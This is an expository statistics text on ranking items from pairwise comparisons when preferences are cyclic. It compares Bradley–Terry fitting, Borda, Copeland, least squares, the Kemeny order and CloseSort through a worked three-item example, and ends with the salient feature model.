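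All three errors are 39 percentage points. If the fit underestimates A's chance against B, it must overestimate A's chance against C by the same amount to match A's total wins, and the same applies to B and C. With three items and equal counts, the fit can therefore only shift the three probabilities in the cycle by the same amount, which it does until the triangle sum is zero.

The fit can also contradict majority choices that contain no cycle. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.99. If each pair is compared equally often, the fit predicts that B beats A 67% of the time.

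### The order depends on which pairs people compare

If people compare A with C ten times as often as the other two pairs, the fitted order reverses to C, B, A, even though no preference has changed.

| Comparison | True probability | Fit with equal counts | Fit with ten times as many A–C comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.953 | 0.560 | 0.388 |
| B beats C | 0.998 | 0.605 | 0.433 |
| A beats C | 0.269 | 0.661 | 0.325 |

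To match each item's total wins, the fit must now have the same error on all three pairs when each pair's error is multiplied by its number of comparisons. The error is 56 percentage points for A–B and B–C, but only 6 for A–C. The fit is therefore accurate on A–C, which has most of the comparisons, but predicts the wrong favorite in the other two pairs.

A much smaller imbalance can change the order. B overtakes A once people compare A with C about 1.64 times as often as the other pairs. C overtakes A at 2.06 times and overtakes B at 2.67 times, so any of the three items can come first, depending on how often people compare each pair.

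If the Bradley–Terry model held, the schedule would not matter in a large dataset, because the fit adjusts each item's record for the strength of its opponents. This adjustment assumes that an opponent is equally strong against everyone. In the example, C is strong against A and very weak against B, so the fit wrongly treats A's many meetings with C as evidence that A is a poor item.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* recommends using the fitted probabilities to report the share of wins each team would expect if it played every other team equally often. With cyclic data, this does not remove the effect of the schedule. After the extra A–C comparisons, the calculated shares are 36% for A, 52% for B and 62% for C, while the true shares are 61%, 52% and 37%. If people have compared every pair, weighting each comparison by one over the number of comparisons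 of that pair is a better correction, and it restores the Borda order. Weighting cannot supply results for pairs that nobody has compared.

The fitted order depends on how often each pair is compared, which is a problem whether or not the cycle is a distortion. If people really rank the items A, B, C but something distorts their choice between A and C, asking about that pair more often gives the distortion more weight. If people's preferences really are cyclic, no order matches all three pairwise preferences, and the number of questions about each pair determines which order the fit returns.

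Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, give an even simpler case. Of three rock-paper-scissors players, one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. If each pair plays equally often, the model correctly gives the players equal scores, but it predicts that every game is an even contest when the results are certain. If rock and scissors play each other more often than the other pairs do, the model ranks rock first. If they play twice as often as either other pair, for example, the model predicts that rock beats paper 60% of the time, although rock always loses to paper.

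*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that statistical analyses often assume that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' strengths, although in practice the two may be linked. For example, a knockout tournament gives winners more games, and those games are against other winners.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The same behaviour has a more general description that also covers models that compute scores from features or with a neural network. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected Bradley–Terry training loss is a constant plus a weighted sum over the compared pairs. Each pair's weight is the share of comparisons that involve it. The quantity summed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability p and the predicted probability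 q,

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when the prediction is right and grows as it gets worse. With enough data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities, where "closest" depends on which pairs are in the data. In the running example with equal counts, the divergences are 0.40 for A–B, 0.49 for B–C and 0.32 for A–C. With ten times as many A–C comparisons, the first two rise to 0.74 and 0.82 and the third falls below 0.01.

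More data brings the fitted scores closer to this best approximation, but the predicted probabilities remain wrong when the comparisons don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial comparisons from two sources, one that followed a Bradley–Terry model and one that did not but had that same model as its closest Bradley–Terry approximation. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it did not.

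Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the model fits exactly. Let P(A, B) be the share of records in which A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. The model can reproduce the comparison probabilities if and only if there is a positive function h such that

P(A, B) / P(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair in the data. One way to guarantee this is to draw the chosen response from one distribution and the rejected response from another, independently of each other. In that case h(A) is A's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. The data need not arise this way for the model to fit, but whenever it does fit, some pair of independent distributions gives the same comparison probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong for datasets in which someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one,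 since the two are then closely related.

Equal counts remove the effect of the schedule. Okahara and colleagues point out that a balanced design also isolates the part of the preferences that scores can express when comparisons record a margin of victory, but not when they record only a winner. In the running example, if the log-odds were margins, a least-squares fit would give A a score of 0.67, B a score of 1.00 and C a score of −1.67, which puts B first. The Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses puts A first. The rankings differ because B's advantage over C is twice A's advantage over B in log-odds, but B's probability of beating C is only 4.5 percentage points higher than A's probability of beating B.

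This also makes a fitted Bradley–Terry model an unreliable baseline for measuring cycles. Spearing and colleagues define the intransitivity of a pair as the difference between its true log-odds and those of the Bradley–Terry model, but Okahara and colleagues object that cycles distort this baseline. In the running example, the size of the difference for A and C, measured from the fitted model, is 1.67 with equal counts and 0.27 after the extra A–C comparisons, though people's preference between the two is the same.

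### Maximum likelihood and random walks can disagree

Some methods called Bradley–Terry can return an order other than the Borda order. Makur and Singh use "Bradley–Terry ranking" for the order given by their random walk, which ranks items by the share of time the walker spends on each. This order matches the maximum likelihood order when the Bradley–Terry model holds, but may differ from it when the model does not hold.

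Suppose A beats B 72% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood ranks A above B, because A's two win rates add up to 0.92 and B's to 0.88. The random walk ranks B above A, because it gives more weight to wins over strong opponents. The walker spends the most time on C, and it moves from there to B more often than to A because B beats C more often than A does. As a result, it spends 30% of its time on B and 28% on A.

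Makur and Singh prove that such disagreements can occur very close to the Bradley–Terry model. They construct ever larger tables in which one item's expected number of wins, when each pair meets once, exceeds another's by a fixed amount, but the walk ranks the two items the other way round. As the number of items n grows, the table's average departure from the model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the smallest departure their test can detect shrinks at the same rate. A departure near the limit of detection may therefore make the ranking depend on the fitting method.

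### A more flexible curve does not help

Replacing the logistic curve with another that never falls as the score difference grows would not make the model fit the cycle. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a way to learn such a curve from the data. The method starts with ordinary Bradley–Terry scores and sorts the pairs by difference in score. Wherever a larger difference goes with a lower win rate, it averages the neighbouring rates, and it repeats this until the rates never fall as the difference grows. It can then adjust the scores to suit the new curve and keep alternating between the two steps.

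The curve can take almost any shape, but it must never decrease, and it must satisfy σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). The higher-scoring item therefore always has a predicted probability of winning of at least one half, so no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. Fang and colleagues explain this limit by noting that a table for n items contains n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities, but the scores provide only n − 1 free differences (4,950 probabilities and 99 differences for 100 items). A new curve changes how differences become probabilities, but it adds no parameters for individual pairs.

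In the running example with equal counts, the first update of the curve averages all three results and predicts 74% for A over B, B over C and A over C. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.46 to 0.33, but the prediction for A over C rises from the logistic curve's 66% to 74%, further from the true 27%.

Learning the curve helps when the items have a consistent order and only the curve's assumed shape is wrong. Yamasaki generated artificial results from a curve with heavier tails than the logistic, and the learned curve usually improved the ranking of pairs held out from training. In one setting, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 for a perfect ranking rose from 0.78 to 0.80. Rankings also improved in most tests on Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. Part of the gain probably comes from ties, because the learned curve can be flat at one half,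 which leaves close pairs undecided. Too many updates caused overfitting and worsened the predictions.

A flexible curve can also serve as a baseline for detecting intransitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) builds such a baseline by modeling the win probability as a non-decreasing function of the gap between two items' Borda scores, which stands in for the gap between their unknown scores. If the data depart from this baseline by more than noise allows, a badly chosen curve is unlikely to be the reason. But such a departure need not mean a cycle. The four cars described earlier have an obvious order, yet no curve applied to differences in score can reproduce their probabilities.

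## Drawing one order from cyclic comparisons

When majority choices form a cycle, every possible order contradicts at least one of them, so a ranking rule needs a criterion for choosing among orders. Among the common rules, Borda ranks items by their chance of beating a random opponent, Copeland by the number of opponents they usually beat, and least squares by scores fitted to the log-odds. Kemeny picks the order that the comparisons make most probable. In the running example, Borda and Kemeny return A, B, C; least squares returns B, A, C; and Copeland returns a three-way tie.

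### Borda counting

The simplest rule sorts items by their number of wins. If people are equally likely to compare any pair, an item's expected number of wins is proportional to its Borda score. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) proved that counting wins recovers the Borda order for any win probabilities, even those that violate weak stochastic transitivity. The paper calls this rule Copeland counting, but that name usually refers to a different rule, described below.

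Suppose there are n items and, on average, m comparisons of each pair, and let Δ be the gap in Borda score between the item in place k and the next one down. Counting wins finds the top k items, with an error probability of at most 1/n¹⁴, if

Δ ≥ 8 √(log n / (nm)).

Each item takes part in about nm comparisons. If two items are separated by a gap of Δ, the better one should win about nmΔ more comparisons, while chance shifts each win total by about √(nm). The total number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to (n log n)/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it. The log n factor arises because all n totals must be accurate at once. To recover the whole order, every gap between neighbours must be large enough to detect.

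No other method can do much better. If the gap can be as small as one seventh of √(log n / (nm)), then every method will, for some comparison probabilities, pick the wrong top k at least one time in seven. This holds even if the comparisons are known to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The theorem guarantees only the Borda order, which is A, B, C in the running example. As an earlier example showed, an item can usually beat every other item and still come second in a Borda order.

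Choosing each comparison based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) describe a method that works in rounds. To find the top k items, it compares every undecided item with a random opponent in each round and updates the item's share of wins. Once that share is clearly above or below the boundary between places k and k + 1, the method puts the item in the top or bottom group and stops testing it. The required margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

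With the adaptive method, an item far from the boundary drops out early, whereas a fixed schedule gives every item as many comparisons as the closest pair needs. If the Borda scores are evenly spaced, the adaptive method needs on the order of n² comparisons instead of n³, ignoring logarithmic factors. It saves few comparisons if all the top items share one score and all the others share another.

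Heckel and colleagues also prove that assuming the Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no probability is close to 0 or 1. When results are nearly certain, a sorting method can use about n log n comparisons instead of n² log n. But sorting saves comparisons by inferring that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C, and this inference fails in a cycle. In one simulation, Heckel and colleagues replaced a growing share of the probabilities in a ten-item Bradley–Terry model with random numbers. Their method kept finding the item with the highest Borda score, while two methods designed for data with a consistent order failed more and more often.

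### Copeland counting

An item's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats more than half the time. An item that beats all the others has the highest possible score, so it ranks first. If there are no cycles or ties among the majority choices, the scores of n items run from n − 1 down to 0, and the ranking agrees with every majority.

In the running example, each item beats exactly one other, so ranking by the number of items beaten leaves all three tied. This rule ignores the size of each majority, so A's 95% against B counts the same as C's 73% against A. If people do prefer the items in a cycle, a tie may be a fair summary, but it doesn't help someone who has to pick one.

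Copeland counting also needs many comparisons of close pairs. If i beats j with probability 0.51, it takes about 6,800 comparisons for the observed majority to be right 95% of the time. With too few comparisons, chance can hide a cycle. If people compare each pair in the running example five times, A has about a 12% chance of winning most of its comparisons with C, and the rule then returns A, B, C with no sign of the cycle.

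### Least squares and the transitive part

HodgeRank, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, looks for scores whose differences are as close as possible to the log-odds. If the data cover every pair and all pairs have equal weight, it minimises

Σ [L(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j))]²,

where the sum runs over the pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to s(i) to zero gives

Σ L(i, j) = Σ (s(i) − s(j)), with both sums over all items j.

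Only differences between scores matter, so we can require the scores to add up to zero. The right side is then n times s(i), and

s(i) = (1/n) Σ L(i, j).

Each score is the average of a row of the log-odds matrix, including the zero on the diagonal. In the running example, A scores (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 0.67, B scores (−3 + 0 + 6)/3 = 1.00 and C scores (1 − 6 + 0)/3 = −1.67. The order from highest to lowest is B, A, C.

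The differences between these scores form the transitive part of the log-odds matrix, and the remainder is the cyclic part:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | −1/3 | 10/3 |
| B against C | 6 | 8/3 | 10/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −7/3 | 10/3 |

Score differences always add up to zero round a triangle, so the triangle sum of 10 comes entirely from the cyclic part. For each item, the cyclic part adds up to zero and so gives no overall advantage. A, for example, gains 10/3 against B and loses 10/3 against C. The two parts are therefore orthogonal, meaning that their pair-by-pair products add up to zero. As a result, their sums of squares, 12.67 and 33.33, add up to 46, the sum of squares of the log-odds.

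Jiang and colleagues judge how far to trust the ranking by the cyclic share of this total, which is 72% in the running example. The scores explain most of the data when the share is small, but when it is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to think the scores more informative than the cyclic part. By contrast, *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) describes a common practice in decision analysis of revising inconsistent comparisons or replacing them with a nearby consistent set, which treats the cyclic part as an error.

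A large cyclic part may affect only some places in the ranking. Jiang and colleagues give the example of gourmets who may not agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, though nearly all of them prefer the second three foods to the first three. The researchers also ranked six films from Netflix ratings. For *Witness* and *October Sky*, the cyclic effect in two triangles was about four times the gap between the two films' scores. Across four ways of combining the ratings, each film's rank ranged from first to third.

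The order B, A, C contradicts two of the three majority choices, including the choice of A over B, which A wins 95% of the time. Applying the same least squares method to the differences p(i, j) − p(j, i) gives the Borda order A, B, C, so the two rules differ only in the scale they use.

B's first place depends on a probability so close to 1 that it is hard to estimate. B scores higher than A only if its log-odds against C exceed 5, a win probability above 99.3%. Suppose people compare each pair 20 times, and A beats B 19 times, B beats C all 20 times and C beats A 15 times. The observed log-odds for B against C are infinite, so we apply a standard correction and add half a win to each side in every pair. The scores are then 0.51 for A, 0.38 for B and −0.89 for C, which puts A first.

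Unlike a plain average of rows, least squares also works when some pairs have no comparisons, as long as the compared pairs connect all the items. It requires solving n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ operations. But if we weight each pair by its number of comparisons and the data are cyclic, the order depends on how often each pair is compared, as it does for the Bradley–Terry fit. The order changes from B, A, C to B, C, A when A and C are compared ten times as often as the other pairs.

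### Describing the cyclic part with few triangles

With three items, the cyclic part is a single flow round one triangle. With more items, it is a sum of such flows, which can be written in many ways. Among four items numbered 1 to 4, the flow from 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 2 equals the flow 1, 2, 3 plus the flow 1, 3, 4 minus the flow 1, 2, 4, because the sides they share cancel. Singh and Davidov look for the sum that uses the fewest triangles, which in this case is the single flow 2, 3, 4.

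If the whole cyclic part comes from one triangle among ten items, the 21 other triangles that share a side with it also have non-zero sums, so listing every triangle with a non-zero sum would not find this description. Singh and Davidov's procedure first estimates the cyclic part for every pair and tests which values differ from zero. It then counts how many sides of each triangle have values that the test finds to be non-zero. It adds the triangles with three such sides to the score model, then those with two, then those with one, and stops as soon as a test no longer detects a lack of fit.

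They prove that the selected triangles can express the true cyclic part with probability approaching one as the number of comparisons of each pair grows. The procedure also finds exactly the right triangles if no two share more than one item and the tests become strict enough. These results apply to comparisons that record a margin, with data on every pair. They also assume that the simplest description is the true one, which the data generally cannot confirm.

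Suppose the scores of three items fall in equal steps of a, and a cyclic part of size b favours the first item over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The log-odds of choosing the higher-scored item are then a + b for neighbouring items and 2a − b for the first against the third. Strong stochastic transitivity fails once b exceeds a/2, but the majority choices form a cycle only once b exceeds 2a.

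### The Kemeny order

The Kemeny order maximises the sum, over all pairs, of the log-odds in favour of the higher-ranked item. It is also the maximum-likelihood order, the one a person is most likely to reproduce by making each comparison once. In the running example, the answers match A, B, C about 26% of the time and any other given order at most 3.5% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases, the answers form the cycle itself.

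| Order | Total log-odds | Majority choices it contradicts | Rule that returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | C over A | Borda and Kemeny |
| B, C, A | 4 | A over B | None of the four |
| B, A, C | 2 | A over B, C over A | Least squares |

The other three orders reverse these and have totals of −8, −4 and −2.

In a Kemeny order, each item beats the one directly below it at least half the time, since otherwise swapping the two would raise the total. The least squares order B, A, C fails this condition. An item that usually beats each of the others always comes first in a Kemeny order, because moving it up from any lower position would raise the total.

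The two rules cannot disagree completely, however. The log-odds of the top item in a Kemeny order must add up to zero or more, because otherwise moving that item to the bottom would give a better order. By the same argument, those of the bottom item must add up to zero or less. Least squares ranks items by these sums, so it never puts the Kemeny winner below the Kemeny loser. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2000 theorem by Saari and Merlin that, for votes, the Kemeny winner ranks above the Kemeny loser in the Borda count and the Borda winner ranks above the Borda loser under Kemeny's rule. Beyond that, the two orders can differ in any way.

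Finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large set of comparisons. A standard exact method finds the best order for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n items. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) reports a running time of 0.44 seconds for 18 items. At the same rate of growth, 40 items would take about seven weeks.

### CloseSort

Liu and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm, CloseSort, for log-odds matrices of rank two. In such a matrix, every row is a combination of the same two rows, and we can give each item i a point h(i) = (x(i), y(i)) in the plane such that

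L(i, j) = x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

The right side is the determinant of the two points. It is positive, so i usually beats j, when h(j) lies less than half a circle anticlockwise from h(i). Three items spread round the origin can therefore form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case h(i) = (s(i), 1), where all the points lie on a horizontal line and the determinant is s(i) − s(j). If both coordinates are free, the same formula gives the simplest blade-chest model.

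Every nonzero log-odds matrix for three items has rank two, so the algorithm is exact for the running example. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Find the points. One choice is A = (0, 1), B = (−3, 0) and C = (1, −2). The determinants are 3 for A and B, 6 for B and C, and 1 for C and A, as required.
2. Add a closing vector equal to minus the sum of the points, which is (2, 1).
3. Sort all four vectors anticlockwise by angle. The closing vector is at 27 degrees, A at 90, B at 180 and C at 297.
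4. Cut the circle just after the closing vector and read off the order A, B, C.

To see why this works, we can place the vectors end to end, with the closing vector first and the others in the order of a ranking. They sum to zero, so they form a closed polygon. Twice the polygon's signed area is the sum of the determinants of all pairs of vectors, taken in the order in which they appear. The terms that involve the closing vector cancel because the other vectors add up to its opposite. The remaining terms add up to the total log-odds of the ranking.

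The best order is therefore the one whose polygon has the largest area. Swapping two edges that meet at a clockwise turn increases the area, so the largest polygon turns only anticlockwise and its edges are in order of angle. In the running example, it has corners at (0, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 2) and an area of 4, half the total log-odds of 8. Sorting A, B and C by angle without the closing vector would give the right circular order but wouldn't show which item comes first. Finding the points from a complete matrix takes on the order of n² steps, and sorting them takes on the order of n log n.

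The polygon also shows how far the winning order is ahead of the second-best order. Let δ be the smallest determinant of two neighbouring vectors on the circle, including the closing vector. If δ is positive, the second-best order's total is 2δ lower than the winner's. In the running example, the closing vector and A give δ = 2, and the second-best order is B, C, A, with a total of 4.

Larger matrices estimated from data seldom have rank exactly two, so Liu and colleagues apply CloseSort to the closest rank-two matrix. Let E be the sum, over all pairs, of the absolute differences between this matrix and the original. The log-likelihood of the resulting order is at most E below the best possible, and the order is certain to be the best if E is less than δ. A larger threshold would not guarantee the best order in every case. For example, if the log-odds of A against B fall from 3 to 2 and those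 of C against A rise from 1 to 2, the total change is 2 and the orders A, B, C and B, C, A tie.

In practice, the order often stays optimal with larger remainders. When random remainders totalling up to 4δ were spread over 8, 12 or 16 items, it stayed optimal in every trial. At 64δ, it stayed optimal in 36% of trials with 8 items and in all trials with 16, where the same total is spread over more pairs.

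Forcing a matrix to have rank two can also remove noise. Liu and colleagues simulated 5,120 sets of 14 items whose true log-odds had rank two. With 64 comparisons of each pair, CloseSort's order was closer to the true optimum than the exact Kemeny order of the observed data in 85.7% of sets. This advantage depends on the true log-odds having rank two, which would be unknown in a real application. CloseSort also needs data on every pair, so it does not extend directly to sparse comparisons.

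### A test on scores from AI judges

Liu and colleagues also tested CloseSort on Arena-Hard, a set of questions for language models. They divided 63 models, all from 2024 or earlier, into nine groups of seven with similar ability. Ten AI judges had scored the models' answers. For each judge, each group and each of 40 blocks of five questions, the researchers built a log-odds matrix from the number of questions on which each model outscored each of the others. The majorities formed a cycle in 1,249 of the 3,600 matrices, or 35%.

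The closest rank-two matrices captured 89.2% of what Liu and colleagues call log-odds energy, the sum of the squared log-odds. They measured the quality of an order by its normalised regret, which is the best possible total log-odds minus the order's total, divided by the sum of the absolute log-odds. In the running example, the least squares order has a regret of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. On the matrices with a cycle, CloseSort's average regret was 0.055, 44% lower than the 0.099 for the rule they call Borda. That rule sums each row of the log-odds matrix, so it is the least squares rule described above, not a ranking by Borda scores.

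CloseSort did better than all the other rules on the matrices with a cycle, but its lead over Copeland counting was much smaller, at 0.016. Copeland did better on the matrices without a cycle and was slightly ahead over all 3,600. The rank-two approximation left a cycle in only 103 of the 1,249 cyclic matrices, so most of CloseSort's advantage came from matrices that the approximation had made transitive. Seven items have only 5,040 possible orders, so an exact search is easy. CloseSort's speed matters for longer lists. With 18 items and the points already known, it was about 8,400 times faster than the exact method.

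These cycles appeared when results were pooled across five questions on which different models did well, as in Condorcet's paradox with questions in place of voters. They are not evidence that any judge had cyclic preferences, because each judge scored every answer separately and so its preferences on a single question had to be transitive. With only five questions in each block, some cycles are probably due to chance. Regret measures how well an order fits those five questions, not how well it would predict the results on new ones.

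### Why the rules disagree

The four rules disagree on the running example even though they all use the exact probabilities, so more data would not make them agree. Each suits a different purpose. Borda counting is suited to choosing one item that will face a random opponent, and the Kemeny order to making a list that should agree with people's strongest pairwise choices. Least squares is useful mainly for separating the transitive part from the cyclic part, and Copeland counting for showing that no item stands out.

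None of the rules depends on what caused the cycle. Suppose a person really ranks the items A, B, C, but some irrelevant detail makes C look better than A when the two are side by side. Borda counting and the Kemeny order then recover the true ranking. Now suppose the person really ranks them C, A, B, and a detail makes B look far better than C. The comparison probabilities could be the same, and every rule that returns an order would put the person's favourite last. If the person has no ranking and prefers the items in a cycle, all of these orders are wrong. Since the same probabilities fit all three cases, telling them apart requires other information, such as which features of the items the person was comparing.

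## The salient feature model: one ranking that produces cyclic choices

Item features can help to separate cases that have the same comparison probabilities. Bower and Balzano's salient feature model assumes that a person ranks the items on all their features, but compares any two of them only on the features that stand out for that pair. The choices can therefore form a cycle even though the person has one ranking. If researchers know the items' features and which ones people use for each pair, they can estimate the weight of each feature and use those weights to work out the full-feature ranking, which scores every item on all its features.

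### Comparing items on what sets them apart

The idea that people switch features from pair to pair is much older than the model. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than three points, the employer picks the one with the higher IQ, and otherwise the one with more experience. Suppose applicants X, Y and Z have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of experience, but Z to X because of IQ.

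Tversky tested this rule on 36 students who chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He kept the 15 students whose early answers fitted the rule, and gave them new profiles designed around the smallest gap in ability that each student seemed to consider. Their choices formed a cycle in 30.7% of all the groups of three applicants. The rule predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting transitive preferences predicted 19.9%. As in his experiment with gambles, Tversky had selected the participants, so these rates don't apply to people in general.

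He also proved a more general result about people who convert the difference between two items on each feature into an advantage or disadvantage, then add up the results. If the conversion multiplies each difference by a fixed weight, the total is the difference between two scores, so the choices are transitive. With three or more features, no other kind of conversion guarantees transitivity. A person who gives small differences less than proportional weight will therefore have cyclic preferences among some possible items.

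Economists have a related theory of what catches a buyer's attention. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, measure how much a feature of a product stands out by

|a − m| / (a + m),

where a is the product's value on that feature and m is the average over the products on offer. In their example, a shop sells a French wine for $20 and an Australian one for $10. The buyer values their quality at $30 and $20, so a buyer who weighed quality and price equally would be indifferent. For the French wine, the measure is 5/35, or 0.14, for price and 5/55, or 0.09, for quality. Price stands out, and the buyer takes the cheaper wine. A restaurant charges $40 more for each bottle, which lowers the figure for price to 0.04. Quality now stands out, and the same buyer orders the French wine.

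In this theory, the buyer gives extra weight to the feature that stands out and less to the other, and in the extreme case ignores the other entirely. The three economists had already applied the idea to gambles in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, where people give too much weight to the payoffs that stand out. Both theories use the undistorted valuation as the benchmark, and the full-feature ranking has the same role in Bower and Balzano's model.

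### The model

Each item i has a known feature vector x(i) with d entries. The weights w₁ to w_d are unknown but the same in every comparison. A known selection function S gives the set of features, S(i, j), that people use to compare i and j. The log-odds that i beats j are

L(i, j) = Σ w_k [x_k(i) − x_k(j)], with the sum over the features k in S(i, j).

As in the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic function turns these log-odds into a probability, p(i, j) = σ(L(i, j)). If S always selects every feature, the model is the Bradley–Terry model with scores computed from the features, and it cannot produce a cycle.

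The full-feature ranking orders items by s(i), the weighted sum of all d features. The Bradley–Terry model with features uses the same score.

The model uses the same weights for comparisons and for the ranking, so the only distortion comes from leaving features out. Bower and Balzano contrast the model with the work of Shah and Wainwright and of Heckel and colleagues, who define the ranking from the choices, by each item's chance of beating a random opponent. In the salient feature model, the ranking is defined separately from the choices, which are evidence about the ranking but may contradict it.

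Bower and Balzano propose a simple selection function called top-t. For each pair of items, it picks the t features with the largest absolute differences between the two. They define it using the variance of the two values, which is a quarter of the squared difference and so puts the features in the same order.

### How the running example arises

Suppose A, B and C are shoes. Comfort and style are scored in points, and durability is the number of years a shoe lasts beyond the first. The weights are 1.5 for comfort, 3 for durability and 0.5 for style.

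| Shoe | Comfort | Durability | Style | Full-feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

For example, A's score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 0.5 = 6. The full-feature ranking is B, A, C.

Now suppose people compare each pair on one feature only, the one with the largest difference:

| Comparison | Difference in comfort, durability, style | Feature used | Log-odds | Log-odds on all features |
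|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2, −1, −1 | Comfort | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | −0.5 |
| B against C | −1, 2, −1 | Durability | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 |
| C against A | −1, −1, 2 | Style | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | −3.5 |

The log-odds of 3, 6 and 1 match the running example, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In each comparison, people notice the one feature on which the winner is far ahead and overlook two on which it is slightly behind. If they used every feature, B would beat A 62% of the time and A would beat C 97% of the time. The log-odds on all features add up to zero around the triangle, so the triangle sum of 10 comes entirely from the features people overlook.

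The Borda scores and the Bradley–Terry fit with equal counts both give the order A, B, C, which wrongly puts A above B. Both methods use only the results, in which A's win over B looks like strong evidence that A is better. Under the salient feature model, that win is evidence about comfort alone. Each deciding difference is 2, so dividing the log-odds by 2 recovers the exact weights of 1.5, 3 and 0.5. Scoring the shoes on all their features with these weights gives the correct order.

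Least squares on the log-odds also returned B, A, C, without using the features. It succeeds because the example is symmetric. Each feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and decides one comparison by the same margin, so each item's least squares score is exactly two thirds of the difference between its full-feature score and the average of 5. If A lasted six months longer, its durability would be 1.5 and its full-feature score 7.5, which would put it first. But the same features would decide each pair by the same margins, so the probabilities would not change and least squares would still put B first. The salient feature model would correctly put A first.

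### The estimator

With many items and noisy answers, estimating the ranking takes five steps.

1. For each comparison, subtract one item's feature vector from the other's.
2. Set the differences on unselected features to zero. For A against B, (2, −1, −1) becomes (2, 0, 0).
3. Run a logistic regression of the outcomes on these masked differences, without an intercept. The coefficients are the estimated weights.
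4. Score every item on all its features with these weights.
5. Sort the items by score.

Masking applies when fitting the weights but not when scoring the items. Without step 2, the method is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with features. In the running example, that fit can match any three scores up to a shared constant, so it gives the same order as the plain Bradley–Terry fit: A, B, C. It also can't determine the weights, because each shoe's features add up to 3, so raising all three weights by the same amount raises every score equally and changes no prediction. With masking, each comparison depends on only one weight, so the data determine all three.

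The regression minimises a sum with one term for each comparison,

log(1 + e^u) − yu,

where u is the weighted sum of the masked differences and y is 1 if the first item won and 0 otherwise. This term is a convex function of u. Since the selection function is fixed in advance, u is a linear function of the weights, so the whole sum is convex in the weights, which rules out false minima as it does for the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Convexity would not be guaranteed if the selected features depended on the unknown weights, for instance if people looked only at whichever difference mattered most to them. Makhijani and Ugander proved that a certain class of models cannot both allow cycles and have a convex loss, but the salient feature model is outside that class.

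Recovering the weights exactly requires the exact probabilities. Suppose people compare each pair 20 times, and A beats B 19 times, B beats C 20 times and C beats A 15 times. Durability decides every comparison of B with C, and B always wins, so the estimated weight of durability grows without limit. Adding half a win to each side, as in the earlier least squares example, gives weights of 1.28, 1.86 and 0.52. A then scores 4.42 and B 4.23, so A wrongly comes first. In their tests on real data, Bower and Balzano kept the weights finite by penalizing large ones.

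Like the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with features, the method can also rank items that nobody has compared. A new shoe, D, with 0 for comfort, 1 for durability and 4 for style has a full-feature score of 5.0, which puts it third, behind B and A. D differs most from each of the other shoes in style, so the model predicts log-odds of 2 against A, 1.5 against B and 1 against C, which correspond to win rates of 88%, 82% and 73%. All four ranking rules in the previous section would put D first, whether or not the choices among the other three form a cycle.

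### The selection function must be known

The estimator assumes that the researcher knows which features people use for every pair. A mistake about a single pair can change the ranking. Suppose people compare A and C on comfort, not style, and so prefer A 82% of the time. A researcher who assumes that they use style will conclude that people dislike it, and will give it a weight of −0.75. The scores become 6 for A, 5.25 for B and 0 for C, which puts A ahead of B. The researcher can't detect the mistake from the comparisons, because each one depends on a different weight, so the three weights can fit any three log-odds exactly.

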